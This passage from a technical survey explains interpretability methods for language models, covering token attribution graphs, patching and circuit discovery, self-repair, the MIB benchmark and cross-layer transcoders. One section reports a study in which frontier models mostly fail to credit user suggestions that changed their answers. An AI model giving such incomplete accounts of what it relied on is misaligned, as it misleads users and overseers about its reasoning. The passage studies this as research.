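Walker and Ewetz turned this calculation into a general method called CAGE. Its "attribution graph" has tokens as nodes, unlike the graphs over internal features that other researchers call by the same name. CAGE starts with any ordinary attribution method and applies it to every generated token, scoring all earlier tokens and not only those in the prompt. It sets negative scores to zero and divides each token's incoming scores by their total. If $A$ is the resulting table, with one row per token, the total influence along all paths is

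$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. $A$ holds the direct links, $A^2$ the paths through one intermediate token, $A^3$ the paths through two, and so on. The series ends because a token can depend only on earlier ones. For an answer of several tokens, CAGE adds their rows of $Y$ and reports the entries for the prompt.

The researchers compared CAGE with direct scoring on Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (4 and 8 billion), using five underlying attribution methods. One dataset gave the model nine facts and asked it to list three. Another contained arithmetic word problems padded with the words "Unrelated sentence." The third was MorehopQA.

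Coverage on the arithmetic problems is the fraction of relevant prompt sentences that received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40% and a maximum of 134%. The gain averaged about 87% for two of the underlying methods, ReAGent and a form of occlusion, but about 9% for the other three. Coverage also favours an even spread of credit, although a model may rely on some sentences more than others.

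CAGE did better than direct scoring in all 120 deletion tests, which removed whole sentences from the prompt. Half of the tests used RISE, the area under the curve of the original output's probability as sentences are removed. The other half used MAS, which also measures whether the sizes of the attribution scores match the drops in probability. Lower is better for both. The average improvement was 11% on the facts and MorehopQA and 16% on arithmetic, but some differences were negligible, such as 0.185 against 0.184.

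Walker and Ewetz also tested their assumptions on 100 examples. With occlusion on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, RISE worsened from 0.186 to 0.212 when they stopped normalising the scores, and to 0.214 when they also allowed negative scores. With attention multiplied by integrated gradients, RISE improved slightly without normalisation, from 0.351 to 0.346. They still conclude that relaxing either condition consistently makes the results worse. They present CAGE as an abstraction for following influence and don't claim that the transformer combines influences linearly.

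### The cost of long reasoning

In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much written reasoning interferes with tracing an answer back to the prompt. They gave Qwen-3 8B a task that involved finding several items scattered through a long text, then used a version of layer-wise relevance propagation to score how much each token contributed to the model's correct answers. When the model reasoned before answering, the share of the total score assigned to its own text rose from about 80% to over 90%. The top-scoring 10% of prompt tokens included 26% of the relevant ones when the model answered directly, but only 9% when it reasoned first.

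Following every path takes a lot of computation. A text of $n$ tokens has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of an earlier and a later token. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) reports that inputs in GAIA2, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, average 12,374 tokens, or about 77 million pairs. Most methods also need a separate run for each output token. Pan and colleagues put the time for integrated gradients at over 10 hours for one 5,000-token generation.

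Their own method, FlashTrace, saves time because an attention head copies the same vector $v_j$ from token $j$ to every position that reads it, apart from the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$. For a span $S$ of output tokens,

$$\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij},$$

so FlashTrace can add up the weights first and compute each vector once. It scores a token by how much the span's combined vector would shrink without that token's contribution. The scores on the reasoning tokens then become weights for a second round, which explains those tokens in terms of earlier text. Each round costs about as much as running the model once, and the researchers report a speed-up of more than 130 times over existing methods.

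FlashTrace's efficiency has drawbacks. Contributions that point in opposite directions at different positions cancel in the combined vector. The method also takes the attention weights as given, so it can't explain why a head attended where it did. A few rounds may miss influence that passes through many steps.

In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example of the missing paths with a model that reasons about images. The relevant part of the picture, an officer's cap, ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct scoring, 51st when they followed only the strongest path and 2nd when they added up all paths. Their sum has the same form as CAGE's, with a factor that weights paths by length. They chose this single case as an illustration, but it shows that many weak paths can together outweigh a strong one.

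Another approach, FlowTracer, builds its graph from attention patterns and keeps the routes that lead to the answer. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026), which introduced FlowTracer, cautions that the method requires the answer's position to be known and that its graphs may become noisy in contexts of 16,000 tokens or more.

### Scores that add up to a measured change

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the separate table of links. The method runs the model twice on the same written response, once with the original prompt and once with chosen prompt tokens masked, and records the difference in the response's log-probability. It then works backwards through the model to divide this difference among the masked tokens. At each operation, it uses the actual change in output divided by the actual change in input, whereas ordinary gradients use the slope at one point.

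In attention, the weights and the copied values can both change. Suppose a weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and a value from 1 to 3. Their product rises from 0.2 to 1.8, a change of 1.6. DeltaTrace multiplies the change in value by the average weight ($2 \times 0.4 = 0.8$) and the change in weight by the average value ($0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$). These add up to the full 1.6. A token can therefore get credit for redirecting a head's attention, an effect FlashTrace leaves out. The scores can be negative, and they add up to the measured difference. But they can't distinguish alternative causes from joint ones, because the same calculation gives each input 0.5 for both OR and AND.

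DeltaTrace had the best RISE score of seven methods on ten of 13 tasks with Qwen3-8B. It took 11.40 seconds in total for 16 examples and used 18.76 GB of memory, compared with 12.16 seconds and 21.49 GB for FlashTrace with one round. Both methods did worse when the model had to look up more items in a long text. Recall in this table is the fraction of the relevant text that a method placed in its top 10% of prompt tokens.

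| Items to look up | Recall, FlashTrace | Recall, DeltaTrace | RISE, FlashTrace | RISE, DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46% | 67% | 0.068 | 0.072 |
| 4 | 40% | 47% | 0.113 | 0.145 |
| 8 | 8% | 14% | 0.352 | 0.429 |

The fixed 10% may explain part of the fall in recall, since eight relevant sentences take up more of the prompt than two. The tests in the table also gave conflicting results. DeltaTrace found more of the text that people would call relevant, but removing FlashTrace's top tokens lowered the response's probability faster.

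Computing exact Shapley values would be far slower than any of these methods, since each extra prompt token doubles the number of subsets. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) computes exact values in a time that grows only with the square of the number of tokens, but for a different predictor. This predictor finds the places in the context most similar to the current one and chooses the next token by a vote among the tokens that follow them. The researchers report accuracy gains of 11–23% over other methods on two benchmarks. However, a context token can raise the vote for an output token only if the two are identical. The "4" in the question about Martha Coolidge would get no support from her name, so the method suits answers that quote their source better than answers the model works out.

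### What averaging into sentences loses

Tracing influence between sentences instead of tokens makes the problem much smaller. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning traces that averaged 4,208 tokens, or 144 sentences. A trace of that length has nearly 9 million pairs of tokens but only about 10,300 pairs of sentences. The researchers add that a sentence often matches one step of reasoning.

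Three of the five attribution methods in the CAGE experiments remove or replace whole sentences, so they score sentences directly. For the other two, which use integrated gradients, CAGE scores each pair of sentences by averaging the scores between all their tokens. If one token in a 20-token sentence scores 0.8 and the rest score 0, the sentence scores 0.04, the same as if every token scored 0.04. Averaging can therefore hide a single decisive name or number. Xiao and colleagues also object that a sentence about a medicine may contain both a benefit and a risk, each with its own source, and a user may want to check them separately.

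Averaging can even create a path of influence that doesn't exist between individual tokens. Suppose the model writes "The director is Martha Coolidge and the film came out in 2004", taking the name from one sentence in the prompt and the year from another. It then answers with a letter count that depends only on the name. At sentence level, the source of the year influenced the model's sentence, which influenced the answer, so the source of the year gets credit for the letter count.

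### Letting the model write something else

DeltaTrace and its tests keep the written response fixed. They show which parts of the prompt made that response likely, but the model might have reasoned differently if the prompt had changed. Finding out what it would have written requires generating a new response from the changed prompt.

Bogdan and colleagues did this for sentences within the reasoning. They chose ten difficult mathematics problems that DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect reasoning trace for each. At every sentence, they had the model continue 100 times from just before it and compared the final answers with those from continuations that included it. If $S$ is the original sentence and $T$ the sentence the model wrote in its place, the importance of $S$ is

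$$D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer} \mid T,\; T \not\approx S)\;\big\|\;p(\text{answer} \mid S)\,\big],$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The condition $T \not\approx S$ discards replacements that mean much the same as the original.

By this measure, the most important sentences were those that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including ones where the model reconsidered an earlier step. The researchers also ran a test that takes less compute, in which they interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer at once. In that test, sentences that carried out calculations changed the answer most. The researchers explain that the answer may depend on a calculation that the model is bound to do once it has chosen a plan. Replacing that calculation changes little, because the model soon does it again.

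They also blocked all attention to a sentence while keeping the later text fixed, to measure that sentence's direct effect on each later one. These effects agreed only weakly with the resampling results, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, because resampling is noisy and also includes indirect effects. But with correlations this low, one method can't replace the other for judging a particular sentence.

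Resampling also takes a lot of compute. A trace of 144 sentences takes 14,400 continuations, and if each is half as long as the original trace, the model has to write about 30 million tokens to explain one response. The result shows which reasoning steps mattered but doesn't link them back to the prompt.

### Asking the model what it used

Attribution would take much less work if models could report what they had relied on. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested whether they can. In October 2026, they gave models general-knowledge questions along with an answer suggested by the user, and required the models to end each response by naming any supplied information their answer depended on. The researchers then removed the suggestion and asked each question four more times. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had originally given the suggested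 answer but repeated it at most once without the suggestion. They counted it as non-influential if the model repeated the answer at least three times or had not followed the suggestion in the first place. They excluded cases where the model repeated the answer exactly twice.

Their measure, balanced accuracy, averages the share of influential suggestions (those that changed a model's answer) that the model credited and the share of non-influential ones that it left uncredited. Guessing scores 0.50, and eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them credited only 1–31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of the influential suggestions, but also 65% of the non-influential ones. GPT-5.5 did better, crediting 55% of the influential suggestions and 23% of the non-influential ones.

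Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on their own responses, replacing only the final statement with the one the removal test showed to be correct. Balanced accuracy rose from between 0.49 and 0.80 to between 0.85 and 0.90. Training a model to admit the influence in its reasoning instead raised accuracy there to 0.74 but left the final statement at 0.50, so a user who saw only the answer would have learned nothing about the influence. Training also has to cover different kinds of information, because models trained only on user suggestions became worse at reporting the influence of other sources, such as retrieved documents. After training on four kinds, Qwen3-8B was still wrong in about one in six cases, mostly because it credited information that agreed with its answer but had not changed it.

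The removal test can miss an influence, as occlusion does with the OR function. If a model would have given the same answer from memory, the test counts the suggestion as non-influential, even if the model actually copied it. Zhou and colleagues say that their test measures whether the answer depends on the information, not whether the model used it internally.

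## What do interventions on internal parts show?

Removing a suggestion from a prompt shows whether the answer depends on it, but not which parts of the model carried the information. To find those parts, researchers keep the prompt the same and change a value inside the model. The value may be the output of an attention head, an MLP or a single neuron, or the strength of a transcoder feature, as in the next section's experiments.

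Researchers developed many of these methods on one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small does this. The model has 117 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They measured its performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name in 99.3% of them.

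### Patching one head

Activation patching uses three runs of the model. The first, on the clean prompt, gives the normal logit difference. The second is on a corrupted prompt that has the same form but lacks the information that determines the answer, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". The researcher saves every head's output from this run. The third run uses the clean prompt again, but the researcher replaces one head's output with the saved one, and all later layers compute from the changed value. If the logit difference falls from 3.5 to 2.5, the patch had an effect of −1. Repeating the third run for each of the 144 heads shows which ones affect the logit difference most.

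Researchers can also copy a clean value into the corrupted run, which can give a different result from corrupting a value in the clean run. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, as in the OR function, corrupting one changes nothing, but restoring one in the corrupted run brings the answer back. If both heads are needed, as in the AND function, corrupting one destroys the answer, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

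### From heads to connections

A large effect could mean that a head contributes to the answer directly or that it passes information to another head that does. Path patching separates these cases by changing a head's output only along chosen routes. Wang and colleagues began with the direct route to the logits, which runs through the residual stream and the MLPs but no other attention head. Patching this route made a large difference for only a few late heads. Three of these, which the researchers called name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two others lower the correct name's logit, so patching them raised the logit difference.

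Researchers then looked for what the name movers depend on. A connection into an attention head can enter through its query, its key or its value, and researchers patch each separately. Four earlier heads strongly affected the name movers' queries, and patching them made the name movers attend more to "John". One step further back, the researchers found heads that detect a repeated token. Together, these heads detect that "John" occurs twice, steer attention away from it and copy the remaining name. The full circuit has 26 heads.

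A more specific corrupted prompt can show what information one part of a model passes to another. The heads that detect repetition might pass on the repeated name or its position. Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from sentences where only the position information differed. This lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the four heads that read from the repetition-detecting heads. Changing the name but keeping the position produced less than 8% of that drop.

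If the model eliminates the repeated name, as the circuit suggests, then repeating both names should cause errors. The researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, so that both names occurred twice. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name in 23% of the passages, compared with 0.7% normally. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, it preferred the wrong name in 0.4%. The researchers concede that someone could have found these passages without knowing the circuit.

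### The gradient shortcut

Exact patching takes one run for every part or connection. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections between its heads, MLPs, input and output, if each head's query, key and value count separately. The first automated circuit discovery methods patched such connections directly and discarded the ones that made little difference. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the separate runs with an estimate. For a connection from part $u$ to a later part $v$,

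$$\text{effect} \approx \big(z_u^{\text{corrupted}} - z_u^{\text{clean}}\big) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial\, \text{input}_v},$$

where $z_u$ is the output of $u$ and $M$ is the metric, such as the logit difference. One run on each prompt gives the outputs, and one backward pass gives all the gradients, so each further connection costs only a multiplication of two vectors. This is edge attribution patching; attribution patching is the general name for the shortcut. Averaged over their tasks, it recovered known circuits better than the earlier automated methods.

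The estimate is a form of input times gradient, with the corrupted run as the baseline, so it too can be wrong about large changes. *AtP* (2024) identifies two situations in which the estimate misses important parts. One is saturated attention. Suppose a head attends to only two positions and scores the first 6 points higher than the second, which gives the first 99.8% of the attention. A patch that puts the second position 6 points ahead of the first changes the attention weight by 0.995. But the softmax is nearly flat at the starting point, so the gradient-based estimate of the change is only 0.03.

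The other situation is cancellation, where a head raises the output by one route and lowers it by another. The two terms in its gradient then nearly cancel, and a small error in either can hide a real effect. For saturated attention, *AtP* proposes recomputing the softmax exactly. For cancellation, it proposes running one backward pass per layer, with the gradient through that layer set to zero, and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. An effect that cancels out in one pass can then show up in another. Integrated gradients, taken between the clean and corrupted values, also help. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) keeps the quick estimate for most heads, flags those where it looks unreliable, and corrects them with a second-order term that accounts for curvature.

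### Choices that change the circuit

All of these results depend on what replaces the original value. Later parts of the model may rely on a head's usual output as a constant, so setting it to zero may disrupt them, and Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results. For their ablations, they replaced a head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. Averaging over the IOI sentences would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, because they all repeat one, and the heads that detect repetition would have looked less important.

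Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) observe in *MIB* that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task. If the prompt replaces a name with a random one, the experiment finds the parts that distinguish the correct name from a random name, which may not be the parts that distinguish "Mary" from "John".

The results also depend on the metric. A head that raises the logits of both names equally does not change the difference between them, although it makes "Mary" more probable. The two heads that lower the logit of "Mary" belong in a circuit that explains what the model does, but a search for parts that improve performance would leave them out.

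Automated methods usually add up a connection's scores over all token positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors this causes. A connection that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another gets a total of 0. A connection with small scores at many positions can also outrank one that is decisive at a single position. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the researchers ranked the connections with and without cancellation, and 17.1% of the top 1% differed. Rankings made by the same method on different samples of the data differed by only 3.9%.

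Their method scores each connection separately at each position. It also scores connections that cross positions, by working out how a head's output would change if the query, or the key or value at one earlier token, came from the corrupted run. They first tested it on sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where the model should write a later year. The position-aware circuits matched the model about as well as ordinary circuits did, but used orders of magnitude fewer connections. Part of this reduction is automatic, because an ordinary circuit that includes a connection must include it at every position.

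Real prompts rarely line up token by token, so Haklay and colleagues label spans by their role and add up the scores within each span. For example, "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. On two models and three tasks, this gave a better trade-off between circuit size and faithfulness than ignoring position. Labels written and applied by a language model gave results comparable to human labelling.

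### When removing a part changes the others

Suppose an attention head adds 3 to the logit of the correct token. When a researcher removes it, a later head that had contributed 0 now contributes 2, so the logit falls by only 1. This compensation is called self-repair. Its size is the observed change in the logit minus the change in the removed head's own contribution, here $-1 - (-3) = 2$. A head that adds 1.5 and has no backup would look more important than the first head, because removing it lowers the logit by 1.5.

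When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, had taken over much of their function. They suspected that this backup behavior came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. However, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that removing one attention layer made another compensate even in models trained without dropout.

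In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads from several families of models running on ordinary text. Many later heads showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, the model predicted the next word better without the head. Self-repair appeared even in heads with no attention or MLP after them, where it was caused by layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so dividing by the new size amplifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this amplification makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, but warn that the figure is only a rough guide.

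Self-repair can also happen without a backup, through erasure, in which a later part cancels some of an earlier part's effect. If the early part adds 1 to a logit and the later part responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Removing the early part also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1, and the measured self-repair is 0.7. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the IOI circuit to the two heads that lower the correct name's logit.

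Two papers from 2026 disagree about which kind of explanation is more common. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats backups as dormant parts that start to matter when others fail. In its version of the IOI experiment, removing the three name movers changed the logit difference, originally 2.57, by 0.28. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. The method measures the effect of removing each head with and without the name movers in place, then ranks heads by how much the effect grows when the name movers are gone.

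This ranking placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time. The best standard method that measured only the intact model did so 67% of the time, and chance is 50%. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the ranking's figure fell to about 40%, so the result depends on which heads are missing. The ranking also requires someone to supply the main heads first. A simpler measure, the change in each head's direct contribution to the two names, did slightly better at 97%, but it requires knowing which two answers to compare.

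Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts were never dormant. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half of the signal for the verdict. They then set these neurons to graded values $\lambda$, where 1 is the normal value, −1 is the value on a matching statement with the opposite truth, and 0 is halfway between. The contribution of a later unit $r$ to the verdict followed a straight line,

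$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda .$$

Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, and lines fitted to three values of $\lambda$ predicted the response at two values in between to within a median of 9% of each unit's range. A backup that switched on when the signal disappeared would instead stay flat at first and then rise. The slope was negative in 52 units, most of which worked against the verdict in the intact model and did so less as the signal faded. On this account, the later head's contribution in the example above might go from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 2, and the logit would still fall by 1.

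The same pattern appeared in seven of the ten IOI heads that the researchers could test in GPT-2 small, although Gong and colleagues use that circuit as their main example of dormant backups. The evidence from the larger models comes from a single task. Ahmad and colleagues chose the later units because their weights promote or suppress words for true and false, so the proportion with negative slopes may differ in other units. The straight line holds only for $\lambda$ between −1 and 1.

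This result also affects how to interpret ordinary ablations. Zeroing a neuron, or setting it to its average, removes an amount of signal that depends on the neuron's normal value on each prompt. The same ablation may therefore remove half the signal on one prompt and reverse it on another.

Rushing and Nanda consider self-repair less serious when the only question is whether a part belongs in a circuit. A few parts have much larger effects than the rest, so they stand out even when the model compensates for much of their loss. A part near the threshold may still be misclassified. Wang and colleagues found a circuit that reproduced 87% of the full model's logit difference by itself. But when they searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the model differently, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the full model's original logit difference.

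### A common benchmark

Papers that use different tasks and metrics are hard to compare. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, standardizes the tasks, models and corrupted prompts. Its tasks are IOI, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object described in the prompt, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and the largest, Llama-3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters.

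To score a circuit $C$, the benchmark keeps the connections in it and gives all the others their values from the corrupted prompt. If $m$ is the resulting logit difference, $N$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every connection corrupted, the circuit's faithfulness is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)} .$$

When $f$ is 1, the circuit favors the correct answer as strongly as the full model does. Each method produces circuits of several sizes, starting at 0.1% of the model's connections, and the benchmark plots $f$ against size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. CPR can exceed 1 because a circuit that leaves out the parts that reduce support for the correct answer favors that answer more strongly than the full model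 does.

The table gives CMD for some of the methods.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen 0.5B | Hard science questions, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | not run |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
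| Attribution patching of whole heads and MLPs | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients did best on average over both measures. Surprisingly, on Qwen the approximations beat exact patching. Mueller and colleagues point out that they ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is so slow. It also tests connections one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. If two connections can replace each other, both get low scores, and a small circuit may leave out both. However, a method that considered many connections at once didn't perform best either.

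Circuits found using average values as replacements did much worse than those found using values from corrupted prompts, with a CMD of 0.29 versus 0.03 on IOI in GPT-2 small. The comparison somewhat favors the latter, because the test itself uses corrupted-prompt values.

A second part of the benchmark tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular concept. For example, adding 17 and 25 involves carrying a 1, while adding 30 and 47 doesn't. If a method has found where the model represents the carry, copying that value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The best results came from a method that trains directions for each concept. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the ordinary dimensions of the model's vectors.

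Later in 2025, three teams entered new circuit-finding methods in a competition on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that averaging the scores of four methods raised CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small to 2.43, from 1.85 for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. Another team dropped connections whose scores changed sign between samples of the data. This gave some of the lowest CMD values, but it did badly on multiple choice in Llama, where its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain edge attribution patching.

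### Learning the scores

In September 2026, a much larger gain came from training the scores directly. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, give every part or connection a score, starting at zero. At each training step they draw a random budget $k$ and turn the scores $s_i$ into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to $k$:

$$\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = k,$$

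where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into that range, and the constant $c_k$ makes the total come out right. Each part then passes on a mixture, with share $\alpha_i$ of its own value and the rest from the corrupted run. Gradient descent adjusts the scores so that the model still gives the original answer. Because the budget changes at every step, the result is a single ranking that should work for circuits of any size. Training also changes many parts at once, so the scores can reflect how they work together.

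The researchers report an average CPR of 5.6 on the benchmark's official leaderboard, compared with 1.95 for the next-best method. Their method beat the runner-up by 46% to 343% on every combination of model and task. The largest model tested was again Llama-3.1 8B.

A CPR of 5.6 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits favour the correct answer more than five times as strongly as the full model does, so they are poor copies of its normal behaviour. CMD, the area between the curve and 1, is at least CPR minus 1, so these circuits would have an average CMD of at least 4.6, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. The training also maximised the logit difference, which the benchmark uses to compute CPR, so a high score is partly expected. A different training goal could aim for a close match to the full model instead.

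Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR. The logit difference has no upper limit, so very high values at some circuit sizes can make up for poor ones at others, and large circuits account for most of the area. They propose compactness, which measures how often a circuit still ranks the correct answer above the wrong one and gives more weight to small circuits. By this measure, their method is ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on which kind of part it scores. Sampling small budgets more often during training put it ahead but lowered its CPR somewhat.

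The learned rankings also carried over between some tasks. In Llama, a ranking learned on subtraction, addition or a task about months worked well on the other two, and the same two attention heads ranked highly for all three.

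## How does an attribution graph trace a computation?

The circuits described so far consist of attention heads, MLPs and the connections between them. To find one, researchers need a set of clean and corrupted prompts, and they can know that a head matters without knowing what it contributes. An attribution graph needs only one prompt, and its parts are features, so researchers can often read each step as a concept. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) and tested it on an 18-layer research model. In a companion paper, Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the Dallas prompt among others.

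### Training a substitute for the MLPs

The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder, which has as many layers as the model. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reproduce the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. If $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the encoder computes how active that layer's features are:

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, \mathbf{x}^{\ell}\big).$$

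Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}$ is the direction to which one feature responds. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The decoder then estimates the MLP output $\mathbf{y}^{\ell}$ from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, \mathbf{a}^{\ell'} .$$

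A feature therefore has one encoder direction but a separate decoder direction for each layer it writes to. Training minimises the sum of two losses,

$$\sum_{\ell} \big\|\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} - \mathbf{y}^{\ell}\big\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\big(c\, \|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\, a_i^{\ell}\big).$$

The first loss measures how badly the transcoder reproduces the MLPs. The second penalises active features, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty approximates a count of the active features. The factor $\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|$ is the length of feature $i$'s decoder vectors joined into one. Without it, training could shrink the penalty by making activations tiny and decoder weights huge.

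The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, of which 235 were active. Ameisen and colleagues estimated training times for Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. Training 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter version would take about 210 hours on one H100 processor, and training 5 million for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours.

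Separate transcoders for each layer are simpler to train, but they produce graphs with longer paths. Models often amplify the same information across many layers, and each per-layer transcoder learns its own feature for it. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph had a path of length 7 made up of only "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this path with features in the first layer. In the researchers' comparison, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. The shorter paths are easier to read, though they may skip steps that the model takes.

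### From a replacement model to a single prompt

The researchers then replace the MLPs with the transcoder and leave the attention layers as they are, which produces the replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers made this test fairly hard by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

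Researchers can't explain a particular output very well using a substitute whose output differs from the original model's half the time, so they build a local replacement model for each prompt they study, with two corrections. They fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original model's run. They also compute the transcoder's error, $\mathbf{y}^{\ell} - \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$, at every layer and token position and add it back as a constant. These constants appear in the graph as error nodes.

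On that prompt, the local replacement model has exactly the same logits as the original model. Even an untrained transcoder would produce this match, because the error nodes would supply everything the features missed. The edges of the graph show how much of the computation the features account for.

Researchers hold the attention patterns fixed, which makes every step between one feature and the next linear and lets them calculate the graph's edges exactly. As a result, the graph doesn't explain where those patterns come from.

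### What an edge measures

The graph has four kinds of node: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the error nodes, and the logits of the most likely next tokens. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is the source's activation multiplied by a linear weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(\mathbf{d}_s^{\ell}\big)^{T} J_{\ell}\; \mathbf{e}_t .$$

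Here $\mathbf{d}_s^{\ell}$ is the direction the source writes at layer $\ell$, and $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the direction the target responds to. The matrix $J_{\ell}$ describes how a vector changes as it travels from the source's position to the target's through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. When source and target are at the same position and no head is involved, the formula is nearly the one Dunefsky and colleagues used for ordinary transcoders, but with several decoder directions instead of one.

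The residual stream that a feature reads is a sum of everything that earlier nodes have written. The encoder multiplies this sum by a fixed direction, so each node's share can be multiplied separately and the results added up. A feature's value before JumpReLU, called its pre-activation, is therefore the sum of its incoming edges:

$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t} .$$

Take an invented feature that promotes the word "Austin" and has three inputs. A "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5, a "capital" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4, and an error node contributes 0.3. The pre-activation is

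$$2 \times 0.5 + 3 \times 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.0 + 1.2 + 0.3 = 2.5 .$$

The error node accounts for 0.3 of the 2.5, or 12%. Since error nodes have no incoming edges, that 12% remains unexplained. The other 88% comes from two features, each with incoming edges that researchers can follow back to the prompt's tokens or more error nodes.

The edges don't show whether the feature needs both of its main inputs to activate. Suppose its JumpReLU threshold is 1. Without "Texas" the pre-activation is 1.5, and without "capital" it is 1.3, so the feature stays active either way. If the threshold is 2, losing either input switches the feature off. The three edges are the same in both cases, just as integrated gradients gave the same scores to the OR and AND functions.

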